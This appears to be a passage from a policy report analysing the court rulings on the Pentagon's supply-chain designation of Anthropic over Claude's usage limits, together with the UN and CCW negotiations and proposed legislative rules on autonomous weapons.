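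Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before it acted. Officials may skip this step in an emergency, for instance if notice would let a suspected terrorist group move its money, but they had shown no emergency here. Michael's memorandum relied on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation, which the company's engineers could have corrected in a letter. Lin cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have given such notice to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a Chinese military company.

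Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave it "an operational veto" and therefore made it a supply chain risk under the 2010 statute. Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, held that the statute's definition is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at positions that a company takes openly in a negotiation. She noted that many software suppliers could slip something harmful into an update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

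The Pentagon also had not followed the required procedure. Hegseth wrote that no milder measures were available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had studied any, and he did not discuss them in his six identical letters to congressional committees. One obvious measure was to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

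The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. The company had mentioned some procurement statutes in passing, but a president who breaks a statute does not necessarily breach the Constitution, and Anthropic had not shown that he had no constitutional authority for the order. Lin still held that the order was retaliation and that an injunction should therefore stop agencies from carrying it out.

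She also wrote that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. A developer can rely on her ruling to challenge government punishment for publicly defending its limits, but not to keep the government as a customer if it objects to those limits.

### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, began his opinion with the wording of the 2018 Act. According to CCIA, he adopted dictionary definitions in which to manipulate something is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so in this sense it manipulates the product and denies its users a function. Bot Mutiny reported that Katsas did not doubt the company's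 "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The difference between the two statutes supports Katsas's reading. Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and courts usually assume that such a change has a purpose. But under this reading Anthropic's competitors fit the definition too, because every major developer trains its models to decline some requests. Only the secretary's own finding that an exclusion is "necessary" separates the suppliers he excludes from those he keeps, and the court deferred heavily to the Pentagon on national security.

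Katsas also relied on the Pentagon's uncertainty about how Claude would behave during an operation. According to the appeals court's opinion, a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an operation abroad, and the Pentagon could not be sure that the model would "perform as needed and intended". This confuses permission with performance, because a contract dispute may leave officers unsure whether they are allowed to use Claude but cannot change what a copy already on the Pentagon's computers will do. The worry is more reasonable for the next version, which Anthropic would train after the dispute.

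Katsas accepted that Hegseth did not have to take milder measures and could make "a clean break" instead of examining how every contractor used Claude. He also held that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, the company had replied, and Hegseth had rejected its request for reconsideration on 3 June. But Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" in February, and an official who has done that is probably harder to persuade than one who has not yet decided.

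Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for that advocacy. On this view, a developer is free to criticise the term, but the Pentagon may exclude it for refusing to sign.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 Act. Because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the Act's list of harmful acts, she read it as covering only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also read the Act's legislative history as showing that the law was aimed at "nefarious actors". She concluded that Congress had not meant the Act to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

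She then argued that if enforcing a restriction counts as manipulation, as the majority's definition implies, a contractor able and willing to enforce one is certain to manipulate its product, not merely at risk of doing so. Whoever replaces Anthropic, she reasoned, would therefore have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's words describe a different kind of threat.

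The list only partly supports Judge Henderson's reading, because it also includes "extract data", which a supplier could do without malice. But the majority's reading makes the word "maliciously" redundant, because a supplier that introduced an unwanted function by honest mistake would still have manipulated the product in Katsas's sense. The dissent therefore reads the text better, though not by a wide margin.

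### The same facts, read twice

Lin and Katsas drew different conclusions from much the same events:

| Fact | Lin, August | Katsas, September |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic insisted on two limits | It took an open position on a contract, which is not sabotage | It builds restrictions into its product, and its motive does not matter |
| An executive asked about Claude's use in an operation | The company took no further action | The Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would work |
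| Anthropic trains each new version | The Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it | The Pentagon needs new versions, and Anthropic shapes them |
| Hegseth ruled out milder measures | Nobody appears to have studied any | He could choose a clean break over delay and expense |
| Anthropic had no notice beforehand | It lost the chance to correct a basic mistake | It replied later and lost, so the omission did no harm |
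| Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal | He was punishing public criticism | He was responding to a refused contract term |

The two rulings on the statutes are compatible. Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition.

The disagreement over motive is harder to reconcile. Part of it arises because the courts were judging different things. Lin was judging the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, both of which went far beyond the contract. Katsas was judging only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and a refused contract term explains that much better than it explains the broader measures. But Lin also found that the designation under the 2010 statute was retaliation. Hegseth made both designations on 3 March, and Michael's memorandum supplied most of the reasons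 for each, so it is difficult to see how speech could have caused one and not the other.

### What the rulings mean for other contractors

Under the 2018 Act, the Pentagon can bar its contractors from using an excluded supplier in work they do for it. A firm that uses Claude to write radar software for the Pentagon and booking software for an airline would have to stop using it for the radar software but could keep using it for the booking software. The two may be hard to separate, because programmers reuse code and the firm might have to prove where each piece came from.

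Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many contractors drop them, the September ruling will have much of the effect of the total ban that the government conceded Hegseth had no power to impose.

In the weeks before the March injunction, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because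 the injunction was by then in force.

Other developers now have to plan for both rulings. If they refuse a term the Pentagon considers essential, they may lose the contract under negotiation and every Pentagon project that uses their model as a component. A large developer with mostly civilian customers could survive that, but a small firm that sells mainly to defence contractors might not, so it has more reason to give in.

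### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth justified skipping the required notice with one conclusory sentence about urgency, and that the judges ignored the Pentagon's own words about the company's rhetoric and ideology.

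Anthropic also complains that it received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The comparison has a basis in precedent, because the D.C. Circuit has held that the government must normally give such groups notice and let them answer the unclassified evidence before it designates them.

Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the petition a week later. They included Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026). They called the Pentagon's reasons a pretext and argued that a lawful process would have examined the risks of the two uses Anthropic had refused. They wrote that "no other court can revisit" the ruling, although the Supreme Court could still take the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also urged a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic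 Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

Full-court rehearings are rare, because a majority of the court's active judges must vote for one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, nevertheless thought in late November that the court would probably grant one in Anthropic's case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive. Those cases are weak evidence for his forecast without a count of the petitions the court denied.

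The court does not appear to have acted on the petition by early December. Even if it agreed to rehear the case, the exclusion would stay in force unless the judges suspended it. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been paused at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August order, which Lin refused to delay by even seven days. The Pentagon can currently keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but civilian agencies can still buy it.

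### Whether the government could compel a developer to supply a model

Hegseth's other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act, never came before a court because he did not carry it out. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them before its other work, if it can. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on the conditions he considers necessary. In 2020 President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators.

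The government would have its best chance of enforcing an order for a version of Claude that Anthropic had already trained. The company could already supply it, so the order would change only the terms. If Anthropic rejected the order, arguing that its usage policy is a regular term of sale, government lawyers could reply that the president's power to set conditions on allocation overrides such terms. Courts have not settled whether that power overrides a developer's usage policy.

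An order to train a new version without any refusals would be harder to defend, because Anthropic could argue that it does not supply such a model. The Act does not cover employment contracts, so the government could not use it to make Anthropic's engineers stay and do the work. Anthropic could also argue that writing the principles a model learns from is expression, which the Constitution generally prevents the government from compelling.

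A president who stretched the Act beyond its wording would also risk losing in court. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to do so.

The government could therefore probably make a developer hand over a model it already sells. It might also get a contractual limit removed, but it would struggle to force the company to build a different model. The first two measures might have been enough for Hegseth, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limit on weapons. The Pentagon would then have had a model that Anthropic considered unfit for the work, and Anthropic's engineers would have had no personal obligation to help.

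### What neither court decided

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may refuse to buy a model that comes with limits on its use, but neither held that the Pentagon is entitled to the model without those limits.

The courts also did not decide whether a machine may select targets or whether Anthropic's limits are wise. Lin recorded the company's view that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, but she did not have to decide whether that was true. Katsas treated balancing the risks of new technology as the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, so he did not have to decide that either.

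Lin asked whether officials had punished Anthropic for publicly defending its restriction on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Katsas asked whether the company controlled what its product would do and had refused an essential term. They could have asked the same questions about an arbitrary restriction, so neither judge needed to consider whether Anthropic's made sense. To decide whether a machine may select a target, a judge would need a law on the subject, and Congress has not passed one.

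## The argument that legislatures and treaties should decide

Supporters of this approach think that neither a company nor a defence ministry should decide alone when a machine may select and engage a target. Congress could set the rule by law for American forces, and a treaty could set one for every state that joined it. ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) argues that states must set the limits. Both sides of the Anthropic dispute accept part of this argument, since Amodei has asked Congress to set limits and Michael said he would welcome it if Congress wanted to act.

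The argument for legislatures and treaties is that a general rule binds every supplier and commander, that legislators and diplomats make it in public, and that it stays in force when the defense secretary or chief executive changes.

### One rule for every supplier and commander

Anthropic's limit applied only to its own contract, so the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. If a US statute had forbidden the same use, the Pentagon could not have avoided the ban by changing suppliers, and no developer would have lost business by complying.

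The statute would limit military use even under contracts with the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic refused, because a new prohibition from Congress would narrow all of those contracts without renegotiation. A developer that signs the clause in effect leaves the question to Congress, or to the Pentagon as long as Congress has no rule on the subject.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia, China and India all stayed out of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster bombs. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, an officer from a member state might have to wait for a person to approve each shot while the enemy's drones fired without waiting. Michael makes the same point in his warning about Chinese swarms.

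How much this matters depends on the harm a delay would do. A ship under missile attack could sink if its response is delayed by a few seconds. An extra hour of checking before an attack on a factory that has been on a target list since January would do very little harm, whatever the enemy does. A rule could cover the attack on the factory but exempt the ship's defence. Armed forces also follow many rules that their enemies break, and their duty not to attack civilians remains even when the other side attacks civilians.

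Rival powers have agreed to give up a weapon before. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia, China and India all joined it. But few commanders thought they needed such lasers. By contrast, both armies in Ukraine depend on drones, and jamming gives them a strong reason to automate them further.

### Public rules for secret weapons

Members of Congress vote on the record, so voters can find out who supported a rule. The terms between Anthropic and the Pentagon, by contrast, became public largely because the two sides fell out and went to court.

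Diplomacy is less open than the argument assumes. A machine-made transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that at talks in Geneva on 3 September 2026, the chair moved the paragraphs on the human role into an informal evening session. Delegates also settled the final wording of November's conference behind closed doors. Outsiders can read the resulting text, but they have to rely on leaks to learn who removed what.

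Checking whether anyone obeys the rule is harder still. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software setting determines whether a drone waits for approval, and its owner can change that setting after the inspectors leave. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Each state would keep a sealed record of every attack, including the video and the operator's actions, and lodge a short code computed from that record. If anyone altered the record, the code would no longer match. Investigators could then check one suspicious strike without seeing all of a country's military data.

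That would help only if the state kept honest records and agreed to open them. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 ban, which has no inspection system. Parties to a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have to tolerate a lot of undetected cheating.

Checking is easier within one country. Congressional committees have a kind of access that no developer has. They have staff with security clearances, and US law already requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations. A statute could require the Pentagon to send them records of who approved which targets within the same period.

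### How long a rule lasts

Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted seven years, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons every year. A statute is harder to change, because both houses of Congress must normally pass the new text and the president must sign it.

Presidents can still waive some limits set by statute. For more than a decade, Congress's annual spending laws have barred exports of cluster bombs that leave more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. These laws set a maximum error rate, which neither Anthropic's policy nor the Pentagon's directive does. But in July 2023 President Biden used a waiver in another statute to send Ukraine cluster shells with a higher failure rate.

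States can also leave treaties. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all withdrew from the mine treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Yet their parliaments voted openly on withdrawal, and the treaty required six months' notice, whereas a company can drop a limit by editing a web page.

Rules this durable take a long time to make. States began discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention in 2014 and still have no treaty, while developers release new models every few months. A rule that named a technology or set a required test score could be out of date before it took effect. A rule about what a person must do before an attack would stay relevant longer, because it need not mention any particular model. Legislators can also give a rule an expiry date so that it has to be reviewed.

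### What Congress has done

In its annual defence authorisation acts, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons. Legislators learn from these reports what the Pentagon has decided, but the Pentagon still makes the decisions.

Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. The act for fiscal year 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use these weapons. The declaration carries no penalty, but it does put a human role into law for one class of weapon.

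Arms Control Today reported that a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026. They include an attempt to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon's standard. A statutory definition would also matter for developers' limits, because Google's reported agreement borrows the word "appropriate" and OpenAI's limit depends on what law or policy requires. But the rules can't become law until both houses pass the same text.

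### Six votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a draft resolution each autumn, and the full Assembly votes again in December. These resolutions are non-binding recommendations.

CADE Project's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Russia and India among the five states that opposed the first draft, while China abstained. In 2024 India switched to abstaining and China abstained again, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

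The full Assembly's counts come from the UN General Assembly's records, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the committee's 2025 vote. The 2026 count comes from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

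| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | CADE Project |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Human Rights Watch |
| Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | UN General Assembly |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | UN General Assembly |
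| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Løvold |

The totals hardly changed, but the text became more demanding. The 2025 resolution asked states to finish a set of draft elements with a view to future negotiations, while the 2026 resolution called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution under President Biden, but in October 2026 it joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel in voting against. Neither China nor India was among the five. For those who want a rule that survives a change of government, the reversal is a reason to seek a binding one, but also a reason to doubt that the United States will accept it.

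In 2025 the United States and Russia also opposed two wider resolutions on military AI, as Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported. The full Assembly adopted one, on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5, according to a UN press release. The other, adopted by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. That is close to what US law already declares to be American policy, and Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A vote against such a text may therefore show dislike of outside rules more than disagreement with what they require.

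### The expert group's draft

The detailed work takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Each of its protocols bans or restricts one kind of weapon, and the newest dates from 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible "instrument", a word chosen to leave open whether it would be binding. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. If an armed force connected a language model in a data centre directly to its drones, with nobody approving the targets, the model and the drones together would seem to fit this definition. The model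 would fall outside it if an officer approved its list of targets.

Switzerland described the draft's logic as a "two-tier approach", which prohibits some systems and regulates the rest. A drone that attacked anything warm within range would be prohibited, because nobody could use it lawfully in a town, while a Patriot battery in automatic mode would be regulated. The group's 2023 report had already listed the kind of limits such regulation involves, on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its use.

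If the first tier covers only weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, it adds little, since using them is already illegal. It might still help weapons reviewers by giving them a common list. The second tier would add more, because existing law does not state how long or how widely a machine may search.

On 3 September the chair explained why he had deleted one paragraph. He said some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but said they could work with the text. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against diluting it further.

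*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the final 15 hours and diluted it further by deleting wording that required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. The transcript gives this some support, because Armenia had welcomed the reliability safeguards in the previous day's draft. If the report is right, the US government opposed international wording on reliability in the same year that it punished a developer whose main stated worry was reliability.

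The chair later told a UN meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Turkey did not want the text to be such a step. According to another UN transcript, it stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement did not create a new legal standard or require "constant direct human control" throughout a weapon's use.

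### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what would happen next. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

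Support for a treaty was broad, though the counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. By its count, the number of states supporting a binding instrument reached 98 during the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes those 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

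The opponents gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. India had argued earlier that a binding treaty would be premature. China's position is harder to classify because the ban it called for in 2018 would cover almost no real weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority kept making concessions on the last night to win over the two countries. A "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, and by about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the conference that week for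 "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been dropped.

The experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker result to Russia, while Løvold and JURIST also blamed the United States.

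The loss of the word "negotiate" matters less than the angry campaigners think, because Russia or the United States could also have blocked the final text if the mandate had been to negotiate by consensus. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the new mandate doesn't commit the experts to either.

States that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, and days later the General Assembly adopted it by a large majority. The mine and cluster-bomb treaties also came from talks outside the CCW. A treaty made this way could have strict terms and would bind developers based in member states if those states passed laws to enforce it. It would not bind Anthropic, Palantir or the Pentagon unless the United States joined.

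### What the polls asked

Surveys show strong public support for controlling these weapons. In a late 2020 Ipsos survey of about 19,000 adults in 28 countries, 62% opposed and 21% favoured the use in war of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Løvold reported that in an October 2026 Dynata survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Support in France and Germany was similar.

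Neither result shows whom people want to make the decision. Someone can support a treaty and still trust commanders to apply it, or distrust autonomous weapons and think a company should refuse to supply them. "Control" is also easy to agree with, because it can mean anything from a total ban to a reporting requirement.

Wording and context can change how people answer polls about autonomous weapons. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans' opposition weakened when the question presented the weapons as protecting US troops or as a response to other countries' programmes. The polls give legislators good reason to take up the subject, but little guidance on what to include in a law.

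### One draft rule and two cases

The ICRC (2026) made some of the most specific proposals in a working paper in August. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Another would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. A school that soldiers have turned into a barracks may be a lawful target because of how they use it, but it is not military by nature, so an autonomous weapon would not be allowed to attack it.

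The rule covers a missile-defence interceptor if a computer launches it, but not if an officer orders the launch. Even when the rule applies, it would permit the launch, because an incoming missile is military by nature. One of the stricter proposals would therefore allow Michael's best example.

The rule limits only what the weapon may be set to attack, so it would not by itself stop the interceptor from mistaking a satellite launch for an attack. A requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable would address that danger more directly, which is a reason to regret its reported deletion in September.

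The rule does not cover an officer who approves a language model's list of 200 sites in bulk, because the officer's approval keeps the software outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The list could include a school that an old file describes as a military building.

The rule covers automatic interceptors, which few people want to ban, but not the practice that could kill far more civilians. The expert group's definition has the same gap. A legislature could close it with a second rule requiring a named person to examine recent evidence about any target that software has proposed, and record what it showed, before anyone approves a planned attack on that target. This rule would not affect missile defence, because interceptions are not planned attacks. Congressional staff could also check the records.

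Following such a rule would take time, but not a prohibitive amount. At ten minutes per site, one reviewer could check the list of 200 in about 33 hours, and 20 reviewers could do it in less than two.
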